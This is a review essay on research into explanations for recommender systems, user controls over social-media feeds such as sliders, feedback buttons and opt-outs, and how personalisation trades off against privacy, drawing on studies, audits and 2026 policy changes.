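An explanation is a statement that a service shows users about why it recommended an item. Researchers also count descriptions that help users judge the item without saying how the software chose it. For example, "It is a funny comedy" can be useful even if the software chose the film only by comparing viewing histories.

Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, list seven aims that an explanation can serve. The invented examples in the right-hand column concern a slow heist film that the film service recommends to a subscriber because people with similar histories finished it. Her favourite actor appears in it for four minutes.

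| Aim | What the explanation should do | An example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Show how the system works | "People with viewing histories like yours finished this film" |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | "We think you like heist films. Is that right?" |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | "We're less sure about this one than about your other recommendations" |
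| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | "A slow heist film. Your favourite actor appears only briefly" |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to watch or buy | "Featuring your favourite actor" |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | "Heist film, three hours" |
| Satisfaction | Make the service easier or more pleasant to use | "Something for a rainy Sunday" |

"Featuring your favourite actor" is true and might persuade the viewer to press play, but she would probably be bored after an hour. The more effective description might put her off, which would spare her a dull evening but lose the service a viewing. Transparency can also reduce trust, for example if the service discloses that it favours its own productions.

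To measure effectiveness, Tintarev and Masthoff used a method from Bilgic and Mooney, who had studied explanations in a book recommender. Participants rate an item after reading the explanation, try the item, and rate it again:

error = rating before − rating after

If the subscriber gives the film 6 out of 7 because of the actor and 3 after watching it, the error is +3, so the explanation oversold the film. If she gives it 3 both times, the error is 0. Overselling one film by three points and underselling another by three would average to zero, so researchers also average the errors without their signs.

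### What explanations are based on

Some explanations refer to similar users, as in Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought". Others refer to similar items the user has bought, watched or liked. Feature-based explanations mention attributes such as an actor or a camera's zoom, and review-based ones summarise what other customers wrote. A language model can turn any of this material into a paragraph written for one reader.

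The most accurate algorithms are often the hardest to explain. In *Algorithmic and HCI aspects for explaining recommendations of artistic images*, Dominguez, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues compared two ways of recommending art. One used a neural network to represent each picture as a list of numbers that mean nothing to a buyer. The other, which was less accurate, used easily named qualities such as brightness and sharpness.

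Engineers sometimes work around this problem by running a simple recommender alongside the complex one. When both recommend the same film, the service shows the simple recommender's reason. That reason may be sensible, but it doesn't describe how the complex recommender chose the film.

### People like explanations, but do they trust the system more?

In a study published in 2000, Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues found that 86% of 210 MovieLens users wanted explanations added to the site. They also compared different displays, and a bar chart of ratings was the most compelling. Mentioning a favourite actor was persuasive too, though responses varied a lot. But as Tintarev and Masthoff point out, the comparison measured how persuasive the displays were, not whether people went on to enjoy the films.

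In *Understanding recommendations by reading the clouds*, Gedikli, Ge and Jannach compared personalised and non-personalised tag clouds, which are groups of keywords describing an item, with an earlier type of explanation. In a later comparison of ten explanation types, content-based tag clouds were particularly good at making the recommender seem transparent and at satisfying users, even though they took more mental effort to read. Users apparently accept a less efficient explanation if they benefit from it.

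The evidence on trust is less consistent. Dominguez and colleagues describe an earlier study by Henriette Cramer and colleagues, in which explaining art recommendations made people more likely to accept them but did not increase trust in the system. Users had to click a "Why" button to see the explanation, which may have weakened any effect. The study tested only one algorithm. Dominguez and colleagues tested two and found that explanations improved satisfaction and made the recommendations seem more relevant, but the effects depended on which algorithm chose the pictures.

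In a hotel experiment by Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, participants trusted the recommender system more and thought better of its explanations when they could explore those explanations further. All participants could ask why the system recommended a hotel, but a randomly chosen group could also ask what guests had reported about a feature, such as the rooms, and then read the comments on one detail. Because everyone had access to some explanation, the experiment doesn't show whether explanations raise trust compared with having none. The researchers also excluded people whose logs showed no real interaction with the system, whereas many users of a real booking site would never open the explanations.

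Explanations don't always persuade people. In *Explanations for Recommended Low-Interest News Articles Fail to Persuade Selective News Avoiders*, Forstner, Starke and Trattner designed explanations to address reasons why people avoid news, including distrust, but these did not persuade the news avoiders. A sentence beside an article may not be enough to change an attitude someone has held for years.

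### A popular explanation can lead to worse decisions

Tintarev and Masthoff expected personalised explanations to help people decide, because people care about different features. They tested this with films and then with digital cameras. In the camera experiment, participants rated four cameras based on short explanations, read Amazon reviews of each, and rated them again. They could also decline to rate a camera.

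| Explanation | Declined to rate the camera at first | Average size of error | Rating of the explanation (out of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bar chart of good, OK and bad reviews | 23.9% | 1.77 | 2.83 |
| Type, brand and price, for everyone | 16.7% | 1.14 | 2.38 |
| The three features that mattered most to the participant | 1.6% | 1.88 | 3.27 |

People liked the personalised explanations more than the standard ones and nearly always felt able to rate the camera after reading them. But their first ratings differed more from their later ones. The results for films were similar.

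The error figures exclude people who declined to rate, and more people declined in the group with standard explanations. If those people would have guessed badly, the figures make the standard explanations look better than they were. But the decliners' average error would have to exceed four points to close the gap, which is unlikely.

A more serious problem is that participants never used the cameras. They based their second ratings on Amazon reviews, which were mostly positive (326 good, 19 OK and 25 bad), so an explanation could appear accurate because it agreed with flattering reviews. To address this, Tintarev and Masthoff ran a fourth experiment in which people watched short films. They concluded from the four experiments that personalisation made explanations less effective, though it may make users more satisfied.

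Participants were also more suspicious of the bar charts than the researchers had expected. One wrote, "Everybody cannot possibly rate this good", and some complained that a chart was based on only a few reviews. People took the charts more seriously when they included some poor ratings, so a shop that hides bad reviews might make its explanations less persuasive.

### After a disappointing result

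Explanations may matter most when people are unhappy with what the system has done. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* studied this with 103 students on a large online course who graded one another's essays. Software combined the grades and adjusted them for harsh or careless graders. Students also graded their own essays, as a measure of the grade they expected, and counted as disappointed if the grade they received was more than two points lower.

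Kizilcec randomly assigned students to one of three levels of transparency. At the low level, they saw their grade and read that it came from their peers. At the medium level, they also read that the software had adjusted the grade for the graders' "bias and accuracy", using an "expectation maximization algorithm". At the high level, they also saw the original grades and the adjustments.

The table shows average trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

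| Transparency | Disappointed students | Other students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed students trusted the system much less than the others when transparency was low or high, but there was no difference when it was medium. Kizilcec concludes that explaining the procedure restored trust and that showing the individual grades undid the benefit. Those grades may have confused students or drawn their attention back to the disappointing result.

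The table only partly supports this conclusion. The gap between disappointed and other students was 1.16 points with low transparency and nearly zero with medium transparency. About three-fifths of that change came from higher scores among disappointed students, and the rest from lower scores among the others. The six groups averaged about 17 people, so differences of this size could easily vary between samples.

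Explanations can also reduce trust by being too simple, according to work on intelligent systems cited by Dominguez and colleagues. That work also found that it matters more for an explanation to be complete than strictly accurate. In addition to a fuller account of the procedure, Kizilcec's high-transparency group saw what each grader had thought of their essay. For a recommender, the equivalent might be showing a musician how many listeners skipped her song.

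### Do explanations make a system seem fairer?

Kizilcec's trust score doesn't measure perceived fairness separately, because it averages students' answers to four questions, about understanding, fairness, accuracy and trust in the other students. Students who answered one question more positively tended to answer the others more positively too (Cronbach's alpha was 0.83).

A laboratory study of software for dividing goods among a group measured perceived fairness separately. Telling people which standards of fairness the software followed did not, by itself, make the division seem fairer. Explaining the results made it seem fairer in some cases and less fair in others. This would make sense if people use explanations to judge the result, because an explanation can show them that somebody else did better.

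Procedures and results may therefore need separate explanations. A subscriber might accept that the film service ranks films by predicted enjoyment but still object when she learns that its predictions are less accurate for people with her tastes.

### "Why am I seeing this?"

*Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* surveyed 515 American adults, who described the transparency cues (short explanations beside posts) in their feeds or sent screenshots of them. Most cues referred to the user's own behaviour, that of people in their network, or a post's being sponsored. Respondents were critical of algorithms and wanted more transparency. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the cues made them more or less critical.

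*Behind the Feed* (2026) classifies explanatory cues by where they appear, how much effort it takes to reach them, how specific they are, and what the user can do next. "Suggested for you" does poorly on most of these criteria, while "Because you liked a video by this artist", with a button for removing the artist, does much better. The classification does not cover whether the stated reason is true.

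A general explanation of how a feed works can also help users judge it. Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, tested several ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed in an online experiment. Every explanation made participants more aware of how the system worked and helped them decide whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations were less useful for judging whether the feed's output was correct or whether the feed behaved sensibly and consistently.

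This is understandable, because a user who knows that Facebook ranks posts by predicted interest still can't tell whether it has wrongly hidden a friend's posts. She would need to see the posts Facebook left out, as users of FeedVis did.

Explanations of individual advertisements can mislead users, even though they seem to solve this problem by addressing the specific advertisement on the screen. Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* summarises research by Athanasios Andreou and colleagues on the explanations Facebook gave for its advertisements. The researchers warned that users would form an incorrect understanding of how advertisers targeted them. An advertiser could also use a common attribute to conceal a more sensitive one. For example, if a company targets smartphone owners who are interested in a particular illness, an explanation that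 mentions only the smartphone is true but omits the interest in the illness, which the user would most want to know about.

### Does the content matter, or only that there is an explanation?

To test whether explanations raise trust and perceived fairness, an experiment could randomly give film subscribers a real reason for a recommendation, no reason, or an empty one such as "We recommend this film because our system selected it for you". If the empty reason raised trust as much as the real one, the increase could not be due to the real reason's content.

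Some results suggest that reassurance can work even when users understand little about the algorithm. The notice in Alves and colleagues' film experiment made the standard list seem fairer without changing it. The medium-transparency text in Kizilcec's study mentioned an expectation maximization algorithm. Few students can have known what that was, but anyone could understand that the software had corrected for bias. Kizilcec acknowledges that a positive response may depend on presenting the method as fair.

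Content matters when people judge the explanation itself. In Tintarev and Masthoff's first film experiment, participants rated personalised explanations 3.09 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.38 for a baseline that did not describe the film's features. This is compatible with content mattering less when people judge the whole service. Someone asked to rate an explanation has to read it closely, whereas someone asked about the service may only remember that it offered one.

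Language models are a particular concern because they can write a convincing reason for almost any recommendation. In a common arrangement, one program ranks the films, and a language model then uses a subscriber's history to explain why the top film suits her. The model might write that she will enjoy the film's clever heist, when the ranking program chose it because it was popular that week. Even if the language model chose the film itself, its explanation is also generated text, not a record of how it chose.

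Engineers could test whether such an explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the real reason for the recommendation. If it mentions two heist films, they could remove both from the subscriber's history and run the recommender again. If the recommendation keeps the same rank, the heist films were probably not the reason, although the system might have learned the same preference from other films.

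Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) report in *Whom do Explanations Serve?* that researchers often score generated explanations automatically by how closely their wording matches a reference text, which is often an online review. A sentence praising a film's acting would get a high score if a reviewer had praised the acting too, regardless of what the recommendation was based on.

User ratings don't detect the problem either, because a subscriber can't see what the ranking program did. A company can also instruct a language model to write persuasive explanations. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, for example, concerns text meant to steer people towards sustainable options. That may be a good cause, but such text could serve it without giving the real reason for the recommendation.

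### Who the explanations were tested on

Wardatzky and colleagues reviewed 124 papers from 2017 to 2022, which reported 158 user studies of explanations in recommender systems. They found that participants did not necessarily represent the people who use such systems. Only 114 of the 158 studies recorded participants' ages. Researchers often recruit through sites that pay people for online tasks. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, one of the largest of these sites, are on average younger and better paid than the population of their country.

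Personality can affect how people respond to an explanation. The review describes a study in which a music service used different persuasive techniques to promote songs by new artists. How well each technique worked depended on the person's personality, and participants weren't very good at judging which would persuade them most, so asking users which explanation they prefer is a poor way to find out which one influences them. Another study found that people with the same personality traits responded differently to explanations for films and for shopping, so a company couldn't safely apply what it had learned on one service to another.

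Studies used such different methods that Wardatzky and colleagues could not combine the results in a meta-analysis, which would have estimated the average size of each effect. Researchers can therefore say which effects appear repeatedly, but not how large they usually are.

### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

The best-supported effects of explanations are that people like them and feel they understand the system better. Explanations can probably also make people more willing to accept recommendations. The evidence that they increase trust is mixed, and the effect depends on the algorithm, the type of explanation and whether the person was disappointed. There is even less evidence on perceived fairness. The least safe assumption is that an explanation people like will help them choose well, since the more popular explanations in Tintarev and Masthoff's experiments led to worse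 decisions.

Most studies measure understanding by asking people whether they understand. In Kizilcec's experiment, students given high transparency rated their understanding lower than those given medium transparency, although they had received the same explanation and more data. Self-ratings can't show whether these students were actually more confused or had realised how complicated the grading was.

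A better test would ask people to use what they had learned. The film service could show a subscriber its explanation, then ask her which of two films it would recommend if she deleted the heist films from her history. Researchers could compare her answer with the system's actual recommendation to see whether she understood the system, and with her self-rating to see whether she was overconfident.

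Researchers need to take the same care with scrutability, which is supposed to let users correct the system. Wardatzky and colleagues found that papers claiming to evaluate it had measured whether people felt in control. Users could feel in control even if the button they pressed changed nothing, so this doesn't show that they can correct the system.

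## Do controls over the feed work, and do users feel in control?

A user has actual control over a recommender to the extent that her actions change what it shows her. Her sense of control is how much she believes they do, and she may underestimate or overestimate their effect. For example, she may feel she has no say in her feed even though skipping videos changes what she sees for the next hour.

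### What a control can change

Controls affect different parts of the system. Some Netflix users in the Belgian study wanted to erase items from their viewing history, and others wanted to pause the algorithm.

| Part of the system | An example | What it may leave unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Delete a video from the watch history | How the system learns from future viewing |
| Profile | Remove "video games" from a list of interests, or delete something a chatbot remembers | The record of behaviour behind the list |
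| Ranking | Move a slider for popular posts, or switch to another feed | The profile |
| Output | Hide a post, or press "not interested" | Everything except that one post |

"Not interested" is hard to classify because it removes a post from the screen and may also be used in the platform's later predictions. Users see the post disappear at once but can't easily check whether their choice affects those predictions. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* that platforms seldom document exactly what such controls do.

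### Controls that do nothing

Users may be satisfied with a control that doesn't work if they can't check it. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Illusion of Control* with an interview study and an online study, using an experimental feed. One setting was a slider for how popular the posts should be, but for some people it put the posts in random order. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When posts didn't match the setting, people easily found reasons to think they did. They often took responsibility when the feed didn't do what they expected.

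Vaccaro and colleagues called these settings placebos, but the result has other possible explanations. Hsu and colleagues, who included Vaccaro, tested four.

| Explanation | Why satisfaction might rise |
| --- | --- |
| Expectations | People expect the slider to improve the feed, so they notice the posts that fit |
| Clicking | People have learned to find it satisfying to click something and see a change |
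| Sovereignty | People like having the option, even if they never use it |
| Randomness | A shuffled feed is more varied and surprising, so it really is better |

The last explanation would mean that the slider was not a placebo. To separate these explanations, the researchers showed 762 American adults a Twitter feed with no slider, a working slider or a placebo slider, and also varied whether the posts started in chronological or random order. The placebo slider raised satisfaction only slightly, much less than in the original study. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect. Satisfaction rose only among people who used the slider, as the expectations explanation predicted. The predictions of the other three explanations failed.

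People chose whether to use the slider, though, and those who did may have been more hopeful to begin with. The task also came in the middle of a survey that took about half an hour, so nobody used the feed for long. A control that does nothing could stop pleasing people after a month, or it could keep pleasing those who never find a way to test it.

Even a small effect like this means that a company testing a new slider needs to give a comparison group a slider that does nothing, just as a test of explanations needs an empty explanation. Controls can also mislead people outside the laboratory. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, Facebook let users limit their data to "Friends Only" but still shared it with apps that those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

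### Audits of feedback buttons

*Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 audit by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons change what it recommends. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups, and the button sent YouTube a different message for each group, or nothing for the control group. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones a person had rejected.

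| What the button sent to YouTube | Share of unwanted recommendations it prevented |
| --- | --- |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

So someone who would otherwise have seen 100 unwanted videos would still have seen 57 after using the most effective control and 89 after using the least effective. This ranking makes sense because the software can apply a channel block exactly, while a dislike is one piece of data among thousands. But even a block doesn't stop similar videos from other channels. YouTube objected that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. If so, the buttons may have worked as YouTube intended, but not as many users would expect from their labels.

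TikTok is a harder case, because it relies heavily on how long people watch. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, audited its mobile app with accounts run by software. Each account first simulated an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. It searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest.

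The researchers then cloned the account by replaying its history, so that TikTok treated the copies alike and any later difference between them came from what the researchers made them do. Over the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "not interested". For another 200 videos, half the copies continued doing this, and the other half went back to watching videos on the topic. They ran the whole experiment five times for each topic.

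Both skipping and the button reduced unwanted content. The button usually worked better, even though the copies that used it had just watched the video, which by itself would suggest interest. However, many copies that went back to watching the topic soon had feeds dominated by it again, more often with cooking and fitness than with betting.

Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but whether it is a fault depends on what the user wants. If she has changed her mind about cooking, the feed is responding as it should. If she is trying to stop watching workout videos that make her miserable, and watches a few in a weak moment, the feed undoes her effort. Watch time looks the same in both cases, so this is another example of the gap between engagement and stated preference.

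Audits like these go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found significant changes. Small differences in how the software accounts behaved, such as slightly different topics of interest, also changed the results. Data from TikTok suggested that the recommender might have ignored explicit actions in some set-ups. When an audit finds no effect, the reason may therefore be that TikTok disregarded the test account. Mozilla avoided this problem by using real people, but people who install an extension to investigate YouTube are not typical viewers.

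### Why working controls go unused

A control can work for the people who use it and still change very little overall if few people use it. Suppose a button removes 40% of unwanted videos for anyone who uses it, but only 5% of users do. If all users start with the same number of unwanted videos, the button removes 2% of the total (0.40 × 0.05).

One reason for low use is that people don't find the controls. On TikTok, "not interested" appears only after a long press on the video or in the "Share" menu, which is an odd place for it. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, give three other reasons. People forget about settings pages that are separate from the feed. To express a general wish such as "less gaming" through buttons on individual posts, they have to press dozens of times without knowing whether the system has inferred the general preference. And short videos follow one another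 so quickly that people rarely consider whether they like what they are getting.

That last reason concerns a different kind of control, which is whether users feel in control of their own scrolling. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) found that small changes to the design of TikTok's feed could support users' sense of agency. Participants most liked a version that divided the feed into pages, although its measured effects were relatively subtle. The researchers describe a tension between how well a change works and how intrusive it feels. A company that chose controls only by their popularity could end up with less effective ones.

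### Asking in plain language

Meta has tried to make controls easier by letting people say what they want. Its "Your Algorithm" tool reached all American users of Reels, Instagram's short videos, in December 2025. According to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*, an icon opens a panel where people can add or remove interests and see sample videos for each. Particle.news' *Meta Introduces Instagram 'Your Algorithm' in U.S. as Facebook Adopts Instagram-Style Redesign* adds that the panel lists interests AI has detected and lets people type in their own topics. Alvarado and Waern proposed in 2018 that users be able to see and correct their profiles. The tool lets them do both, at least for the topics Instagram chooses to list.

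Instagram extended the tool to its main feed in June 2026. Bell (2026) reported in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that people could ask for more of a topic but not for more posts from accounts they followed. Later that month, Instagram was testing easier ways to open the tool, such as dragging down the home screen. Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that these experiments still did not address some of users' biggest requests.

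Meta added two controls of this kind, Dear Algo and Your Algo, to its text-based network Threads in 2026. Facebook's version, which Meta calls "an algorithm you can actually talk to", followed in October. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes it as a chatbot prompt for adding or removing interests, and *L’algorithme de Facebook va désormais écouter vos consignes* (24matins, 2026) presents it as an extension of what Instagram and Threads already had. People can open it from the menu on any post. Facebook may ask follow-up questions, and Meta says that recommendations then adapt within the same session (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*).

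These tools change which topics and kinds of post the recommender favours, but they don't switch off personalised ranking or stop Meta from recording what people watch. If a user removes "video games" from her list and then watches gaming clips, the system gets two conflicting signals, and the panel doesn't show which will count for more.

The claims about how well the tools work come from Meta, and nobody outside the company seems to have published a measurement of the tools' effect. Researchers could use Kaplan's method to clone an account used to watch a lot of cooking videos, remove "cooking" from one copy's list and an unrelated topic from another's, and count the cooking videos each copy gets over several weeks. Until somebody does this, the feeling of having been understood is weak evidence that the tools work, because a chatbot's reply could produce that feeling even if the ranking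 hardly changed.

### A system that asks while people browse

Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts built by Barua and colleagues, prompts users about their preferences, so they don't have to remember to use it. A user creates a preference, such as seeing more scientific fun facts or avoiding video games, and Compass drafts a description of matching videos. When a video is a doubtful match, as one about human culture might be for scientific fun facts, Compass asks the user whether it counts and revises the description. It also suggests new preferences, such as avoiding gaming clips after a user watches several and then dislikes one.

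Compass inserts and removes videos in the feed directly. It also simulates the behaviour of a viewer with the stated preferences, so that YouTube's own algorithm learns from that behaviour.

In a ten-day field study, 15 people used either Compass or a baseline version that required them to specify preferences and start the adjustment themselves.

| | Compass | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Times the average person refined a preference | 11.50 | 0.14 |
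| Share of the feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 84.1 | 83.2 |

A single refinement among seven people would give an average of 0.14. The baseline group had a tool for changing their feeds but almost never adjusted it, even though only about a fifth of what they saw was what they wanted. Being asked more often didn't make people find Compass less usable.

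In the baseline group, wanted videos made up about the same share of watch time as of the feed, so people watched them for roughly as long as the unwanted ones. An algorithm that learned only from watch time would have had little evidence of which videos people wanted.

The study can't separate the effect of reflection from that of automation. Compass prompted people to think and also adjusted the feed automatically, whereas people in the baseline group started an adjustment fewer than twice each. Barua and colleagues attribute the better match largely to the automatic simulation. Some of the improvement was inevitable because the software was putting matching videos into the feed. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the study had so few people and lasted only ten days, and prompts that seem helpful in the first week might be a nuisance by the tenth week.

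### Feeds that other people build

Users can choose a ranking made by someone else instead of adjusting the company's. Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, has let anyone create and share feeds since 2023, and it now has more than 100,000 of these custom feeds. When a user opens one, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed's operator, whose software returns a ranked list of posts. Greenwood and Garg (2026) explain in *Paper Skygest* that Bluesky puts no constraints on that list.

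In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) analysed 88,302 custom feeds and interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools. Some creators wanted to provide something useful, such as a feed of good journalism, and often left it to run by itself. Others were building a community around a fandom, a hobby or a science, and spent time welcoming newcomers and removing spam. The creators were unpaid hobbyists, and some paid for servers. They disagreed about whether to earn more than their costs.

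Most of the feeds simply collect posts that contain certain keywords. Creators usually build them with outside tools such as SkyFeed and Graze, because Bluesky's own app has no feature for building a feed. They find it hard to make better ones because they get little feedback and lack Bluesky's detailed interaction data, which few of them have the technical skill to use.

Two academics, Greenwood and Garg, built Paper Skygest, a feed that shows each user posts about research papers from the accounts she follows, newest first. An average of 1,029 people used it each day between March and September 2025. About half of its users hardly came back after the first week, but the rest used it almost as much 16 weeks after starting as in their second week. Pinning a feed takes one decision, which may be why people keep using it longer than a control that needs constant attention. Researchers looking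 for papers also know what they want better than someone casually opening an app does.

A custom feed lets a user choose who ranks the posts she sees, but not how they rank them. Greenwood and Garg have published their code, but a reader of another feed may know no more about its rules than she knew about Facebook's. She can, however, leave that feed without leaving the network.

### Opting out

The simplest request a user can make is for no personalised recommendations. In the European Union, two articles of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, address this subject. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those of the smallest firms, to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must state which criteria matter most and why, and list any options for changing the parameters. Article 27 doesn't require platforms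 to offer any options, but if a platform offers several, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the interface where the ranked items appear.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option for each of their recommenders that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. The option doesn't have to be the default, and it doesn't have to be chronological, so a list of the most popular videos in the country could qualify.

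The United States has no equivalent federal law, but a lawsuit has produced a similar option for teenagers. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by state attorneys general that Instagram and Facebook harmed young people. Among other changes, Meta promised teenagers a feed that its recommendation systems don't personalise (*Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*, 2026). The judgment took effect on 27 August and gave Meta six months to change its products (PPC Land, 2026).

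Instagram announced its version in December. Users aged 13 to 17 can set their home feed, Reels feed or both to show only posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). Parents who supervise an account can make this the default. Adults don't get the option (Bell, 2026, *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*).

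| | Article 38 | Instagram's option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | People of any age in the EU, on very large services | Teenagers in the US |
| What it removes | Profiling | Recommendations from accounts the user doesn't follow, and algorithmic ranking |
| Whether it is on by default | The law doesn't require it | Only if the teenager or a supervising parent chooses it |

*Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, criticises this arrangement. EPIC considers the non-algorithmic feed the settlement's most significant means of reducing compulsive use, but objects that teenagers have to turn it on themselves. It also points out that Meta can keep collecting behavioural data. EPIC would rather limit every user's feed, by default, to data that reflects preferences the user has expressed, and let adults opt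 in to anything more.

Teenagers may have little reason to switch away from the algorithmic feed. Those who opt out can still open it, and a teenager who follows 30 people will soon run out of new posts without it. When Milli and colleagues compared the two kinds of feed on Twitter, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. Meta has agreed to remind teenagers periodically that they can opt out. This might help, because people in the Compass baseline group rarely acted without a reminder.

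Unlike Your Algorithm, this control will get an outside check. An independent auditor and the states will regularly assess whether Meta has introduced the settlement's features and how well they work, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office. The auditor will need to confirm that the feed contains no recommendations and also count how many teenagers use it, because a feed without recommendations could still have hardly any users.

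### Who does the work, and who gets the blame?

The argument for control is that people know things about themselves that no recommender can infer. Compass users got feeds that matched their wishes much better, and in a study by Khan and colleagues, listeners who adjusted their own music recommendations came to see the recommendations as fairer. There is less evidence that feed controls raise trust. The closest evidence comes from Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts slightly, but the participants were making forecasts in an experiment rather than using a feed. The placebo studies measured satisfaction and how much control users felt they had, not trust. If a company did raise trust with a control that barely worked, most of that trust would be undeserved.

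One argument against feed controls is that they make work for users. Compass users refined their preferences more than once a day on average, even though software did most of the work, and the people who make feeds for Bluesky are unpaid. An essay in The New Inquiry about an earlier set of Facebook controls argues that users don't control an algorithm by giving it more information: "you teach it to control you better". At best, it argues, they feel more responsible for what they see. That is overstated as a general claim, because a button that removes 43% of unwanted recommendations does give users some control. But the point about responsibility fits what Vaccaro and colleagues observed, since some of the people who blamed themselves for a disappointing feed had been moving a slider that shuffled it.

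Blame matters most when the feed is harmful. A company that offers an off switch can say that anyone still watching has chosen to, even if most people never found the switch. But a company can offer controls and still set good defaults, and one way to judge a control is by what happens to people who never use it. By that measure, the teenage feed option is worse than another part of the same settlement, a two-hour daily limit that applies to every teenager unless a parent agrees to lift it.

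## When does personalisation feel helpful, and when intrusive?

Users of personalised systems give up data, or let a company collect it, in exchange for more relevant results. But a very relevant result can also show users how much the company knows about them. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, describe how the American retailer Target sent pregnancy-related coupons to a teenager because of her recent purchases. She was pregnant and her family hadn't known, so the coupons caused more trouble than a less accurate prediction would have.

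### Is there a personalisation–privacy paradox?

Using more personal data can make a message more relevant but also make people less willing to respond to it. Researchers call this the *personalisation–privacy paradox*. Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues (2015), in *Unraveling the personalization paradox*, looked for it in Facebook advertisements for a financial company and a dog food brand in the Netherlands. They ran three versions of each advertisement for five days. The table shows the share of views that led to a click.

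| Version | Financial services | Dog food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not personalised | 0.017% | 0.047% |
| Aimed at people who had shown an interest | 0.077% | 0.064% |
| Also reflected their age, gender and location | 0.032% | 0.033% |

The rise from the first row to the second partly reflects a difference in audience, since dog lovers are more likely to click on any dog food ad. The fall in the last row is better evidence of a backlash, but clicks can't show whether people felt watched or just disliked the wording.

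People say they worry about privacy but do little to protect it, a pattern known as the *privacy paradox*. *Privacy Paradox*, a set of marketing-research notes, cites a 2020 finding by Johnson, Shriver and Du that only 0.23% of the advertisements shown in the United States went to people who had opted out of behavioural advertising.

People can, without contradiction, want relevant results and dislike how a company gets them. Their failure to opt out isn't puzzling either, since many don't know what the company collects and have no easy way to stop it.

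Some users know little about how their data is collected. Kim, Barasz and John cite a finding that fewer than 20% of consumers realised they were sharing their web-surfing history when they used an ordinary browser. Goray and Schoenebeck interviewed 21 Americans aged 10 to 17 for *Youths’ Perceptions of Data Collection in Online Advertising and Social Media*. The interviewees mostly knew that their actions in an app affected what it showed them, but they were less clear about location data and how long companies keep information. The people who opted out in Johnson's research tended to be tech-savvy, so others may not have known how to.

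Other people are resigned. When researchers asked paid online workers why they had disclosed personal details in a survey, some said they felt helpless about data in general, and some mentioned needing the money or trusting the platform. Low opt-out rates are therefore weak evidence that people don't mind, though some users surely think the trade is a good one.

People's reactions can also fade. In January 2013 the Netherlands began enforcing a law that made websites ask permission to use cookies, the small files that let companies track visitors. Clicks on one financial company's personalised advertisements immediately fell by 11%, but after nine weeks they were above their earlier level. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that people came to appreciate the openness. People may equally have stopped reading the notices. The data cover only one campaign, with no comparison group, so the cause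 could also be something else.

### What makes a recommendation feel creepy?

Secrecy is one reason personalisation feels intrusive. Aguirre and colleagues had 120 people read an article stating either that Facebook users knew the site used their data for advertising or that they didn't. Participants then imagined messaging a friend on Facebook about a car loan, and saw an advertisement that matched the message loosely or closely.

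| | Loose match | Close match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wish to click, if users knew | 2.67 | 4.38 |
| Wish to click, if users didn't know | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Feeling of vulnerability, if users knew | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Feeling of vulnerability, if users didn't know | 3.66 | 4.62 |

A closer match made people much keener to click when their data was collected openly, but it hardly changed their interest and made them feel more vulnerable when the data was collected secretly. Secrecy didn't make the closely matched advertisement less attractive than the other one, though the Facebook field results might have suggested it would.

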